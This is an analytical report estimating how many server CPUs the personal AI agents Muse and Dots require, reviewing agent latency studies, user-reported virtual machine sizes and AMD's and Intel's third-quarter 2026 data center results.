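In November, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues studied which properties of a CPU make agents faster (*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, 2026). They replayed 39 coding tasks from Terminal-Bench on an Intel Core i9 desktop chip. They used recorded model responses so that the agent would repeat the same steps while they changed one property at a time.

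Clock speed had the largest effect. Raising it from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the CPU's part of a typical task about 15% faster for one agent and 34% faster for eight agents running at once. Most of the gain came below 4.5 GHz. Giving a single agent four cores instead of one sped it up by less than 5%, probably because most of its steps run one after another. Doubling the memory's speed changed the result by about 1%.

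Running eight agents at once, each on its own core, slowed all of them. A typical task ran at about 83% of the speed it reached when one agent used the chip alone, because the cores share memory and part of the cache, a small store of data on the chip.

These results suggest that a cloud company would buy more cores to host more agents, rather than to speed up each one. Chip buyers may also face a trade-off, since processors with many cores usually run at lower clock speeds. Among Intel's Emerald Rapids server chips, an 8-core model reaches 4.2 GHz and a 64-core model 3.9 GHz. However, the researchers did not test server chips, they simulated the GPU's delays instead of running the model live, and coding may not represent other tasks.

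### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What ran | Where the model ran | Share of time in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, 2025 version | Haystack | One B200 | 84.5–90.6% |
| Raj and colleagues, 2025 version | A coding agent | One B200 | 43.8–78.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Code on five benchmarks | Two H100s | 2–29% |
| Park and colleagues | OpenClaw, Hermes and OpenHands | One H100 | 13–48% |
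| Choi and colleagues | Question answering, web search and coding | Google's servers | 10.5–62%, local tools only |

The choice of task explains much of the spread. Choi and colleagues measured shares from 10.5% to 62% on different tasks, using the same model and the same virtual machine. They also left remote web services out of their tool figures, while most of the other studies included them. If they had counted those services as tools, the share for web search would have been nearly 60% instead of 10.5%, even though the CPU would have done the same work.

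The model's speed matters even when the benchmark is the same. On Terminal-Bench, tools took up to 48% of the time in tests by Park and colleagues but at most 17.6% in tests by Yuan and colleagues. A likely reason is that Park's team ran a model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Yuan's team ran models that use all of their parameters, around 30 billion, so they take longer to write the same command. The two teams also used different harnesses, and Park's team tested only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

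Running more agents at once can raise or lower the CPU's share of running time, depending on whether the CPU or the GPU runs short first. In question-answering tests by Choi and colleagues, searches competed for CPU cores, and the local tools became the bottleneck. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPU memory ran out instead. When they raised the number of agents on Terminal-Bench from 15 to 25, the model's output for each agent fell from 30 tokens a second to 10, which would reduce the tools' share of running time.

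Chang and colleagues argue that such a measurement always describes both a workload and the machines it runs on. The same application can be slow because of its model on one system and because of its tools on another. On that view, none of the percentages applies to agents in general, and a company would have to measure its own agent on its own servers.

### Why a share of time is not a number of processors

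An agent can spend a long time running tools while using very little of the CPU. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports measurements of coding agents with two models. With Anthropic's Haiku, tool calls took 28.5% of the time, and the agent used 13.2% of one core on average. With GLM, tool calls took 35.8% of the time, but the agent used only 7.6% of a core.

Energy measurements show a similar gap. The revised paper by Raj and colleagues reports the energy each chip used beyond what it draws when idle. With up to eight requests at a time, the CPU accounted for 10% to 16% of that energy in coding, compared with 61% in document search.

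One GPU can serve many agents at once, so the percentages don't give a CPU-to-GPU ratio either. Yuan and colleagues ran 15 agents on Terminal-Bench before their two H100s ran short of memory. If each agent spent 17.6% of its time in tools, the highest share they measured there, and each tool kept one core busy, the 15 agents would use an average of 2.6 cores. That is 1.3 cores per GPU, a tiny part of one server CPU.

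This rough calculation leaves out the host CPU's work and the moments when many tools run at once, and some tools, such as compilers, can use several cores. With a 90% share, the same 15 agents would use 13.5 cores, and the GPUs would have time to serve many more agents. A high share therefore suggests a need for more cores per GPU, but the 90.6% figure alone can't support the digest's forecast of one CPU for every GPU.

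### How close the studies come to Muse and Dots

OpenClaw is the closest match to Muse among the agents tested. Park and colleagues gave it coding, command-line and research tasks, and Chang and colleagues gave it office work, but neither team had it watch a price or wait for a delivery. Muse also has features that the tests didn't include, such as Sentinel's checks and a separate environment for the browser. The share of time spent on the CPU would also depend on the speed of the models behind Muse and Dots, and most of the tests used much smaller models.

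*Tide* (2026) describes the most similar hosting arrangement, in which each agent gets its own small virtual machine in the cloud. But *Tide* studies how to recover unused memory from these machines, so it doesn't report how much of an agent's running time is spent on the CPU.

Benchmarks also leave out the long waits that make up most of a personal agent's day, such as those between price checks, because they usually run a task from start to finish. Records from working services include more of this waiting. Chang and colleagues examined 178,799 sessions from a single day and found that agents often waited minutes or hours between steps, with their data still in place. Park and colleagues combined their tests with an eight-hour record of 100 agent environments at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. They found that the CPUs assigned to agents' tools were idle more than 80%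 of the time.

Some of the remaining CPU work may be avoidable. In a service similar to OpenClaw, Chang and colleagues found that 24% of the web addresses accounted for 64% of all page fetches. If thousands of Muse users were tracking the price of the same headphones, Meta could in principle load the shop's page once and send the price to all of them.

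## How many CPUs do the users of Muse and Dots require?

If each of the 10 million people who had Muse accounts in October 2026 had a virtual machine running all the time, Meta would need about 78,000 server CPUs. If only one machine in ten were active at once, it would need about 7,800. Ten million Dots machines would need about 590,000 CPUs, because the one Dots machine that testers have described in detail is much bigger and its chip has fewer threads. These numbers are only illustrations, because neither company has published the size of its machines or how many of them share a server, and OpenAI hasn't said how many people use Dots.

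### What users found inside the machines

Meta's description of the Muse machine doesn't give its size. Sheasha writes only that it has "enough storage, CPU, and memory to do real work". The numbers come from users, who can ask Muse to run `nproc`, a standard Linux command that prints how many processors are available. Rohan Adwankar, who also examined Claude Code's cloud machine, got a result of 2 processors, along with 7.7 GiB of memory (8 GB in most reports) and about 100 GB of persistent storage. XenoSpectrum reports that another user found the same processor count and memory. Roach identified the physical chip as AMD's EPYC 9D25, which has 128 cores and 256 threads.

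The evidence for Dots comes from Geekbench 7, a program that times a computer on a set of tasks and publishes the result with a description of the hardware. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az OpenAI dot ágense AMD EPYC processzorokon fut* (2026) ("OpenAI's dot agent runs on AMD EPYC processors") describes a machine with nine cores, 9.73 GB of memory and 32 GB of storage, running on an 80-core EPYC 9V74.

| | Muse | Dots |
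|---|---|---|
| Processors the machine reports | 2 vCPUs | 9 cores |
| Memory | 7.7 GiB | 9.73 GB |
| Storage | About 100 GB | 32 GB |
| Physical CPU | AMD EPYC 9D25 | AMD EPYC 9V74 |
| Cores and threads per CPU | 128 and 256 | 80 and 160 |
| Source of the figures | Commands run by several users | Geekbench 7 results |

The figures for Dots are less reliable than those for Muse. In *Geekbench 7 results suggest OpenAI’s dots agent runs on nine-core AMD EPYC VMs*, Downing (2026) points out that the score circulating on X was uploaded four days before Dots launched, so it could describe a test machine whose size OpenAI later changed. HardverFokusz.hu reports that the machines use either Ubuntu or Debian, two versions of Linux, so there may be more than one configuration.

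The Muse figures could change too. XenoSpectrum notes that Meta hasn't promised users a minimum amount of processing power or said whether subscribers get larger machines than free users.

All of these reports name AMD chips, and none mentions an Intel or Arm chip running either product. But a handful of probes can't rule out that other users' machines run on Intel's Xeon or on Arm chips, especially as Meta has also contracted for Amazon's Arm-based Graviton. Meta and OpenAI have both at least taken an interest in Arm chips for agents. *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026) reports that Arm worked with them and Fujitsu on a method for testing CPUs on agents' work. Arm claims that its chip beat AMD's EPYC 9755 by an average of 20% in those tests, but this is a vendor's comparison with a competitor's chip.

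OpenAI also uses AMD's Turin CPUs as hosts in the servers that hold its own AI chips, called Jalapeño, according to *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* (Roach, 2026). Robert Ho, a hardware vice president at OpenAI, called the choice "pragmatic" and described Nvidia's standalone Arm-based Vera CPU as a little behind in maturity. His view makes an early move of Dots to Vera less likely, but because it concerns host CPUs, it doesn't show which chips the users' machines run on.

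### The basic calculation

A first estimate needs four numbers:

CPUs = users × share of machines active at once × vCPUs per machine ÷ threads per CPU

If each vCPU gets its own thread, a Muse machine takes two of the 256 threads on an EPYC 9D25, so one chip holds 128 machines. On the same assumption, a Dots machine takes nine of the 160 threads on an EPYC 9V74, so one chip holds 17 machines, with seven threads left over.

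| Illustration | Muse on the EPYC 9D25 | Dots on the EPYC 9V74 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per CPU | 128 | 17 |
| CPUs for 10 million users, every machine running | 78,000 | 590,000 |
| CPUs for 10 million users, one machine in ten running | 7,800 | 59,000 |

The assumption that each vCPU is a thread could be wrong. `nproc` counts threads as processors, but a cloud company can also give a virtual machine whole cores. If each vCPU were a full core, an EPYC 9D25 would hold 64 Muse machines and an EPYC 9V74 would hold eight Dots machines. Ten million users would then need about 156,000 CPUs for Muse or 1.25 million for Dots.

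The two companies may differ on this point. Downing reports that the newest Dots results were about six times as high as Muse's in the test that uses all processors at once, although the Dots machine has only 4.5 times as many processors, and they are from an older chip. This may be because Muse's two vCPUs are two threads of a single core and share its resources, while each Dots processor gets more of a core. Meta may also limit each machine's processor time, or other users may have been busy on the same server during the test.

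The nine-core result is also inconclusive by itself. *Для каждого ИИ-агента OpenAI dots выделена виртуальная машина с девятью ядрами CPU* ("Each OpenAI dots agent gets a virtual machine with nine CPU cores"; MPAK, 2026) gives scores of 1,667 for one processor and 9,435 for all nine, which makes nine 5.7 times as fast as one. The processors could be threads that share cores, or they could be nine full cores running programs that don't divide their work perfectly.

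Dots needs more CPUs than Muse partly because the two run on different chips. Muse's EPYC 9D25 would fit 28 Dots machines instead of 17, so 10 million Dots machines would need about 357,000 CPUs. AMD's newest generation, Venice, would reduce the counts for both products further. Venice chips have up to 512 threads, according to an AMD white paper (2026), enough for 256 Muse machines or 56 Dots machines. With the largest Venice chips, 10 million users would need about 39,000 CPUs for Muse or 179,000 for Dots. A forecast of the number of CPUs is therefore of little use without the chip model.

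### How many people use the agents

The 10 million in these examples is close to the latest count for Muse. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). But some of them may have tried Muse once and never returned.

Weekly use is a better guide, though the latest figures are from about three weeks earlier. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, based on Meta's internal data, reports that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and that more than 4 million used it in some way. The larger group could include people who only read the results of a job they had set up earlier. Their agents use CPUs too, so the larger number is better for estimating CPU demand. On October 1, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads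 and 3M weekly users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported more than 5 million downloads.

| Muse users counted | CPUs if every machine runs | CPUs if one machine in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million accounts, October 21 | 78,000 | 7,800 |
| 4 million weekly users, about October 1 | 31,000 | 3,100 |
| 3 million people prompting it each week, about October 1 | 23,000 | 2,300 |

Weekly use probably grew during October, but it's hard to tell how much. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cites an estimate by the app research firm Sensor Tower that 30% of new users in the United States were still using the app seven days after installing it. If 30% of the 10 million account holders were active, Muse would have had 3 million weekly users in late October, no more than at the start of the month. If weekly users had kept pace with downloads, there would have been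 about 8 million. Running all the machines of 3 to 8 million users would take between 23,000 and 63,000 CPUs.

Advertising makes the lower end more plausible. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October, up from 23% in September. People who install an app because they keep seeing ads for it may be less likely to keep giving it errands for a month.

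Dots would need about 59,000 EPYC 9V74 CPUs per million users if all of their machines were running, and about 5,900 if one in ten were.

Not all of that would be new demand, because some Dots users already had a cloud computer from OpenAI. Three days before Dots launched, the developer Manton Reece noted in *Muse’s mission* (2026) that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also gave its users a server with 8 GB of memory. If a subscriber uses a dot instead of ChatGPT Work, only the difference in their CPU use adds to demand. That difference could still be large if the dot works all night and ChatGPT Work ran only when asked.

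### What changes the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 10 million Muse machines that all run on EPYC 9D25 chips.

| Assumption changed | CPUs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 78,000 |
| Five vCPUs share each thread | 16,000 |
| Nine machines in ten are suspended | 7,800 |
| Each CPU has 512 GiB of memory, and every machine reserves its full amount | 152,000 |
| Every user also has a browser machine of the same size | 156,000 |
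| Meta keeps 30% of its capacity free | 112,000 |

These changes can also interact. For instance, running five vCPUs per thread would save few chips if the servers lacked memory for the additional virtual machines.

#### Overcommitment

In Ant Group's eight-hour record, the CPUs assigned to agents' tools were idle more than 80% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how far a company could overcommit its CPUs. At that rate, five such machines could in principle share the threads reserved for one, which gives the 16,000 in the table. A company would stop short of that, because planning for average use leaves no spare threads for busy moments.

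Even while working, an agent leaves most of its CPU capacity unused. One coding agent in the *AgentCgroup* study used an average of 13.2% of one core. If a million Muse agents worked at once at that rate, they would keep 132,000 cores busy, or about 1,000 of the 128-core chips. Giving each agent its own two threads would take about 7,800 chips.

Light errands need far less. The hourly price check described earlier uses one hour of processor time in every 720. If 10 million people each had one such errand, and the checks were spread evenly, the work would keep about 54 EPYC 9D25 chips busy. The actual number would be higher, because a server can't run at full capacity all day and users will ask for more than one price check. But 10 million always-on agents don't necessarily keep tens of thousands of CPUs busy.

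Overcommitment slows all the machines down when too many are busy at once. The limit on it therefore depends partly on how much delay Meta thinks its users will accept from a free product.

#### Suspending idle machines

Suspending a machine saves its state to storage and frees its threads and memory. *The Ten-Millisecond Agent* (Huici, 2026) makes the boldest claim for this method: a server can hold a few hundred machines if it keeps them all running, but hundreds of thousands if it suspends the idle ones. Felipe Huici runs Unikraft, which sells a platform for hosting agents. He says Unikraft's machines resume in about 10 milliseconds with their work intact.

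The smaller figure is plausible, since a server with two EPYC 9D25 chips would hold 256 Muse machines at one vCPU per thread. The larger figure is a vendor's claim about suspended machines, which Huici labels illustrative, and his startup times are for minimal systems. If such a server held 100,000 suspended Muse machines, only 256, or about one in 390, could run at once with two threads each. Agents that only run the hourly price check would stay within that limit, since the check runs for one second in 720, but agents that each spend an hour a day compiling code would exceed it.

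Storage would be a problem as well. If each suspended machine had to save just 1 GB of memory, the server would need 100 TB for 100,000 of them, not counting the 100 GB of files that each Muse user can keep. Meta could store those files on other servers. XenoSpectrum's account suggests that Meta can separate them from the machine, because during a system update, a new virtual machine replaced Adwankar's and took over his old storage.

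That makes it easier for Meta to stop idle machines, but it isn't evidence that Meta does. Sheasha says scheduled jobs are part of what each user's machine handles. A stopped machine can't start a job scheduled for 9:00, so a service outside it would have to keep the schedule and start the machine in time.

#### Memory

Memory can run out before threads do. If 128 Muse machines each held their full 7.7 GiB, one CPU would need about 986 GiB of memory. A CPU with 512 GiB would have room for only 66 machines, and almost half of its threads would have no machine to run. Meta hasn't disclosed how much memory its Muse servers have, so 512 GiB is only an example.

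Overcommitment makes the problem worse, because five times as many machines on one chip would need nearly 5,000 GiB if Meta reserved all of their memory. Overcommitment therefore saves CPUs only if idle machines return most of their memory, as one user found his could, or if Meta suspends them. Larger chips don't solve the problem either, since a Venice chip with 256 running Muse machines would need nearly 2,000 GiB. AMD's white paper lists memory capacity among the limits that its customers increasingly run into.

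Seventeen Dots machines need only about 165 GB in total, because each has much less memory per processor than a Muse machine. If the published configuration is typical, an OpenAI server would probably run out of threads before memory, so OpenAI would have more reason than Meta to overcommit its CPUs.

#### Peak hours and spare capacity

If 10 million Muse machines each ran for one hour a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, they would need about 3,300 CPUs. If they all ran within the same eight hours, they would need about 9,800, and two-thirds of that capacity would go unused each day. Zuckerberg's 10 million users were all in the United States and Canada, where people are awake at roughly the same times. Users in Asia or Europe could use some of the spare capacity if Meta let their machines run on American servers.

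Parallel work makes the peaks higher. 于 (2026) makes the same point in *传媒行业海外AI瓶颈之二* ("Overseas AI bottlenecks, part two"), a research note from the Chinese broker Huafu Securities, but doesn't estimate how many CPUs the peaks would require. The note appears to be the one that 中财网 summarized on September 29, since the date, argument and list of favored companies match.

Companies also keep some servers free in case others fail, and they buy ahead of growth. Muse went from 5 million downloads to 10 million in about three weeks. A company that bought only enough CPUs for its current users would have run short almost immediately, so early purchases could be well above what users needed at the time. If most new users leave within a month, Meta may have bought too many CPUs, but it can use the spare ones for its other services and delay its next order.

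#### Work outside the user's machine

The formula includes only the users' own machines, but Muse's browser runs in a separate one. If every user also had a browser machine of the same size running constantly, the total would double. That is probably too high, since an agent needs the browser only while it is on a website, and Meta can give the same capacity to another user afterward. But a browser loading a complicated page may use its processors much more heavily than the user's own machine does.

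The formula also leaves out the host CPUs that feed work to the GPUs. AMD supplies at least some of these CPUs. On October 27, AMD and Meta announced that Meta was installing AMD's Helios systems, which are complete racks of AI servers, and was already using them to serve Muse. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az AMD és a Meta elmélyíti MI-partnerségét* (2026) ("AMD and Meta deepen their AI partnership") reported the announcement but didn't give the number of racks or CPUs Muse uses.

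### Muse's share of Meta's processors

According to the same announcement, Meta uses millions of EPYC processors. AMD has an interest in presenting Meta as a large and committed customer. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) reports that AMD has also committed $1 billion to Meta's share offering. Even so, both companies put their names to the announcement, and the figure is vague enough that it would be hard to get wrong.

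"Millions" means at least 2 million. If Meta has 2 million EPYC chips, the 78,000 CPUs needed to keep 10 million Muse machines running would be 3.9% of them. If only one machine in ten were running, the share would be 0.4%. For the 4 million weekly users of early October, the share would be 1.6% with every machine running and 0.2% with one in ten running. All of these shares would be lower if Meta has more chips.

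Counting chips understates Muse's share if many of Meta's EPYC processors are older and have fewer cores than the one Muse uses. If the installed chips averaged 64 cores, Muse's 78,000 128-core chips would be 3.9% of the chips but 7.8% of the cores. That share is still small, even under the extreme assumption that every account has a machine running day and night.

The dates also show that Meta didn't build up this stock to serve Muse's public users. According to the Huafu note, AMD had disclosed by July 2026 that Meta had deployed millions of EPYC CPUs across its infrastructure, and Muse didn't launch until September. Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026, but even if all 66,775 employees had a machine running, they would have needed only about 520 EPYC 9D25 chips.

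Muse's CPUs could be a larger share of new orders than of the installed stock. Suppose, for illustration, that Meta buys 500,000 EPYC chips a year. An additional 78,000 would be 16% of a year's purchases, which AMD would notice, while 7,800 would be 1.6%. Meta could also have launched Muse on chips it already owned, without buying any, and the probes can't show whether it did. Both products ran on chips older than Venice, so the probes also don't show that Muse or Dots has created demand for AMD's latest processors.

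The case for a large effect therefore depends on growth. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps in the third quarter of 2026. If a billion of them had Muse machines of the current size, Meta would need 7.8 million EPYC 9D25 chips to run all the machines at once, or 780,000 to run a tenth of them at a time. Using Venice chips would halve both figures. At that scale, a personal agent could require as many CPUs as Meta's entire EPYC stock or only a fraction of that number, depending mostly on how many machines are busy at once.

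## Have agents raised AMD's and Intel's server sales?

Agents in general have probably raised both companies' server sales, but there is little sign yet of an effect from Muse or Dots. In the third quarter of 2026, data center revenue rose 97% at AMD and 78% at Intel. Both quarters ended on September 26. Meta had launched Muse 18 days earlier, and OpenAI launched Dots three days later. By the end of the quarter, server sales had been growing quickly for months.

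### The third-quarter results

AMD's third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, up 45% from a year earlier, and its data center revenue was $8.5 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). The data center figure includes GPUs, and AMD credited the growth to both demand for EPYC and the launch of its MI450 series GPUs.

AMD gave no dollar figure for server CPUs alone, but its executives' comments on a call with analysts allow a rough estimate. Chief executive Lisa Su said that server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises had each more than doubled, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). The company expects its data center AI revenue, which is mostly from GPUs, to overtake server CPU revenue in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会：数据中心营收近乎翻倍* (2026) ("AMD's data center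 revenue nearly doubles"). CPUs must therefore still have been the larger part of data center revenue in the third quarter, at roughly $4.3 billion or more. If server CPU sales had more than doubled, they account for at least $2.1 billion of the $4.2 billion increase in data center revenue, so GPUs explain at most about half of it.

Intel's total revenue rose 21% to $16.5 billion, and its data center and AI revenue reached $7.3 billion, with the strongest data center growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). The $7.3 billion includes revenue from products other than Xeon processors. Martin (2026), in *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*, reports that revenue from chips Intel designs for particular customers more than doubled, but Intel didn't say how large that business is.

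Intel's growth also looks faster because the year before was weak. Its data center revenue fell 1% to $4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to HotHardware's *Intel Rides AI Wave To Strong Q3 Earnings* (2025), while AMD reported 22% growth for the same quarter. Over two years, data center revenue grew by about 76% at Intel and 140% at AMD.

The October 9 digest used a different measure, the companies' total revenue, which had grown 50% at AMD and 25% at Intel in the second quarter. Total revenue growth slowed at both companies in the quarter when Muse came out, because sales of AMD's gaming chips and Intel's PC chips fell. Total revenue is therefore a poor guide to demand for server CPUs.

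### More chips or higher prices?

Neither company's results show how much of any rise in revenue came from selling more chips and how much from charging more for each. Intel had raised its prices three times during the year, according to the October 9 digest, which doesn't give the size of the increases.

The table shows how much the answer depends on them. It treats all of Intel's data center revenue as CPU revenue and assumes AMD's server CPU sales exactly doubled.

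| Rise in average price | Growth in chips sold, Intel | Growth in chips sold, AMD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 82% |
| 20% | 48% | 67% |
| 30% | 37% | 54% |

Even with a 30% price rise, both companies would have sold far more chips than a year earlier. Prices alone would explain the growth only if they had nearly doubled.

The companies' profit margins are consistent with some increase in prices. Intel's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 38.2% to 43%. The operating margin of AMD's data center business rose from 25% to about 34%. But margins also rise when factories waste fewer chips or when companies spread fixed costs such as research over more sales, so margins alone aren't enough to work out how much prices rose.

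A higher average price can also mean that customers bought bigger chips. If a company buys one 128-core processor instead of two 64-core ones, the number of chips halves while the number of cores stays the same. The number of cores sold would measure demand from agents better than revenue or the number of chips sold, but the results don't include it.

### What the companies credited

Su gave agents much of the credit. She told analysts that cloud providers had added significant EPYC capacity during the quarter for personal and enterprise agents, which she said were "quickly becoming the next killer app for CPUs in the cloud." In Eastmoney's translation of the call, she named Muse and Dots as examples of how fast personal agents were growing, and said more than 10 million people had activated Muse in its first six weeks.

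This is the most direct statement from either company that personal agents have led customers to buy CPUs. Su knows what AMD's largest customers order and often how they plan to use it. But she has an incentive to describe a new market as large, and "significant" could mean almost any amount. Her statement also combines personal agents with those that work for companies, so it doesn't show how much of the demand comes from personal agents alone.

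Timing weakens the 10 million figure as evidence. Muse's first six weeks ended on October 20, more than three weeks after AMD's quarter closed, so many of those people signed up too late to affect the sales that Su was explaining. Dots had no public users before the quarter ended.

Su listed other reasons. Large cloud companies were using EPYC servers to run more of their internal services and to expand the computing they rent out. Dozens of companies in finance, communications, retail and healthcare bought EPYC servers for the first time. AMD also said it had gained revenue share, so some of its growth came at competitors' expense rather than from a larger market.

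Some news reports left out these other causes. In *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*, Wheatley (2026) wrote that CPUs were "suddenly back in vogue" thanks to agentic applications such as Muse. The quoted words link to an article from August 4, five weeks before Muse launched. Wheatley also wrote that agents run much more efficiently on CPUs than on GPUs, which is true of the tools agents use but not of the models that direct them.

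Intel was more cautious. Martin reports that it cited strong demand from hyperscalers, enterprises and neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out computing for AI). Intel said agentic AI was "driving increased customer interest" across its planned products, but interest may not lead to sales, and Intel didn't attribute any of the 78% to personal agents.

*Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) mentions a demonstration of Muse Spark Open, a Meta model, on Intel's upcoming GPUs and Xeon platforms. Running a model in a demonstration doesn't mean that Meta hosts Muse users' virtual machines on Intel chips.

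### Demand before Muse

Both companies were talking about agents half a year before Muse came out. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026, Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said that "the CPU has become cool again this year" because agents need CPUs to coordinate their work. Customers were already asking for long-term supply agreements. Su told the same conference that demand for AMD's CPUs had "far exceeded my expectations", according to Tom's Hardware's *'CPUs are cool again,' Intel and AMD reporting spikes in CPU demand* (2026). She attributed the demand to inference, which includes chatbots as well as agents.

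AMD's data center revenue shows the same early start:

| Quarter | Data center revenue, including GPUs | Change on a year earlier | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, 2025 | $4.3 billion | +22% | |
| Fourth quarter, 2025 | $5.4 billion | +39% | About +25% |
| First quarter, 2026 | $5.8 billion | +57% | About +7% |
| Second quarter, 2026 | About $6.7 billion | More than doubled | About +16% |
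| Third quarter, 2026 | $8.5 billion | +97% | +27% |

Some of the changes in the table have causes unrelated to agents. AMD disclosed that its revenue for the last quarter of 2025 included about $390 million from sales of one GPU model to China. The second quarter of 2026 looks stronger partly because it is compared with a quarter in which US export controls on the same GPU had hurt AMD's results.

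In its release for the first quarter of 2026, AMD listed strong EPYC demand first among the reasons for its data center growth, and Su linked CPU demand to inference and agentic AI. On August 4, five weeks before Muse came out, AMD reported that data center revenue had more than doubled and that EPYC demand was accelerating.

Intel's data center and AI revenue also rose, by 59% to $6.3 billion, in the second quarter, which ended on June 27, and its server processor growth was the strongest on record (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that data centers were installing more general-purpose CPUs as AI moved from training toward inference and agents. Intel set these growth records before either personal agent was publicly available.

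Much of the increase in the third-quarter figures therefore came before the quarter began, and the launches of Muse and Dots can't explain that part. Intel's quarterly data center revenue rose by $3.2 billion in a year, and $2.2 billion of that, about two-thirds, had come by the end of June. At AMD, the share was a little over half.

### Could the launches explain the rest?

Data center revenue rose by another $1.8 billion at AMD and $1 billion at Intel between the second and third quarters. Muse was public for about a fifth of that time.

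Customers also have to order server CPUs in advance. If the October 9 digest is right that buyers were waiting 25 to 30 weeks, a company that received its processors on September 26 had ordered them between late February and early April. Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, a Minnesota company that builds servers to order, described shorter waits for Intel parts, telling Kovar in July that they were taking six to eight weeks, sometimes a little longer. Even with an eight-week wait, the company would have had to order at the start of August. Few customers could have seen Muse's success, ordered more chips and received them before the quarter closed, unless they had already reserved supply.

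However, Meta could have ordered processors in the spring, before the launch, because its staff had been using Muse since early 2026. Those orders would then appear in AMD's second- or third-quarter sales. OpenAI could have done the same for Dots. Chipmakers also usually record a sale when they ship the chip, before the customer starts using the server. If Meta bought new CPUs for Muse's first users, most of those sales probably came before September 8.

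Given these dates, the public's response to Muse and Dots can't have caused most of the growth, but preparation for the launches could have.

#### How much Muse could have added

The earlier processor counts for Muse's 4 million weekly users put a rough limit on how much Muse could have added to server CPU sales. Suppose Meta bought all of those chips new in the third quarter at $10,000 each.

| Muse machines running | CPUs | Revenue for AMD | Share of $4.3 billion in server CPU sales |
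|---|---|---|---|
| Every machine | 31,000 | $310 million | 7% |
| One in ten | 3,100 | $31 million | 0.7% |

Meta may have bought chips for more users than it had. At the same price, enough chips to run 10 million machines all the time would have cost $780 million, or 18% of AMD's server CPU sales. That would have been a very large order for a product nobody outside the company had tried. The cost would be lower if Meta shared processors between users or moved existing servers to Muse.

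Agents' effect might also show up in the gap between AMD's forecast and its sales. AMD had expected server sales to grow more than 80%, and they more than doubled. If CPU sales had been about $2.1 billion a year earlier, the extra 20 percentage points were worth around $430 million. AMD had last reported results on August 4, so its forecast probably didn't account for the public's response to Muse.

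The higher estimate for Muse would account for most of the gap between AMD's outlook and its results, and the lower estimate for almost none of it. But AMD might have beaten its outlook because it obtained more chips to sell or because other customers ordered earlier than planned. The gap is small enough that ordinary changes in supply or order timing could hide a real contribution from Muse or be mistaken for one.

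Intel's data center revenue also rose by more than three-quarters, even though every published probe of the two products found AMD chips. This suggests that both companies benefited from demand that had little to do with either product. Personal agents could still have helped Intel indirectly, for instance if Meta's orders left fewer AMD chips for other buyers, who then turned to Xeon, but that explanation is more complicated.

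Intel's sales are also a poor measure of demand because the company couldn't make enough chips to meet it. *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026) reports that Tan was "disappointed" by the shortfall in the quarter. When a company sells everything it can make, a new customer doesn't raise the number of chips sold that quarter, so another buyer waits longer or prices rise. Intel's third-quarter sales would then have been much the same with or without Muse, and any effect would show up in its order book.

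### Other reasons for the growth

Host CPUs for new GPU servers are one source of demand. AMD's Helios racks combine its MI450 GPUs with its newest EPYC processors, and the first racks went to Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle in the third quarter. This demand comes from AI in general, not just from agents. It probably accounts for less of AMD's server sales in that quarter than it will in later ones. Su said the large host CPU contracts AMD won in the quarter, which Kovar calls head node deployments, would build up over the following quarters.

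Enterprise and coding agents fit the timing much better than Muse or Dots, because they had been on the market much longer and both chipmakers were describing demand from agents in March. Su said companies were using agents in software development, supply chains and IT operations, often running many in parallel. Compiling code takes far more processor time than checking a price, so agents working for a thousand programmers could need more processors than agents working for many thousands of shoppers.

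Companies also buy servers for reasons unrelated to AI. They replace old machines, add capacity for databases and websites, and rent more computing from cloud providers. Replacement servers add to EPYC and Xeon revenue just as servers that host agents do, and the results don't show how many were replacements. Some of the first-time EPYC customers may have switched from Intel when their old servers were due to be replaced. AI can also affect when companies buy replacements. A company that hears about shortages may replace its servers a year early, which makes current demand look stronger and reduces sales the following year.

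Supply had also been tight since before the agents' rise. In October 2025, Intel already expected demand for its chips to exceed supply into 2026, although its data center sales were still slightly below the previous year's. Part of Intel's later growth may therefore have come from filling orders it couldn't fill before. Tan credited the third-quarter results partly to "meaningful progress expanding supply", which would have raised sales even if demand had stayed the same.

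These causes overlap, so adding up a separate percentage for each would count some sales twice. For example, an enterprise might replace its old servers with larger ones because it plans to run agents on them, and Intel might charge more for the chips because host CPUs are using up the supply.

### What data would isolate personal agents?

In July 2026, AMD presented its new server CPUs to customers and investors under three headings: general-purpose servers, servers for agents' "sandboxes" (isolated environments where agents run their tools), and host nodes for GPUs. If AMD reported revenue under these headings, the figures would show whether sales for agents were growing faster than sales for general-purpose servers or GPU hosts.

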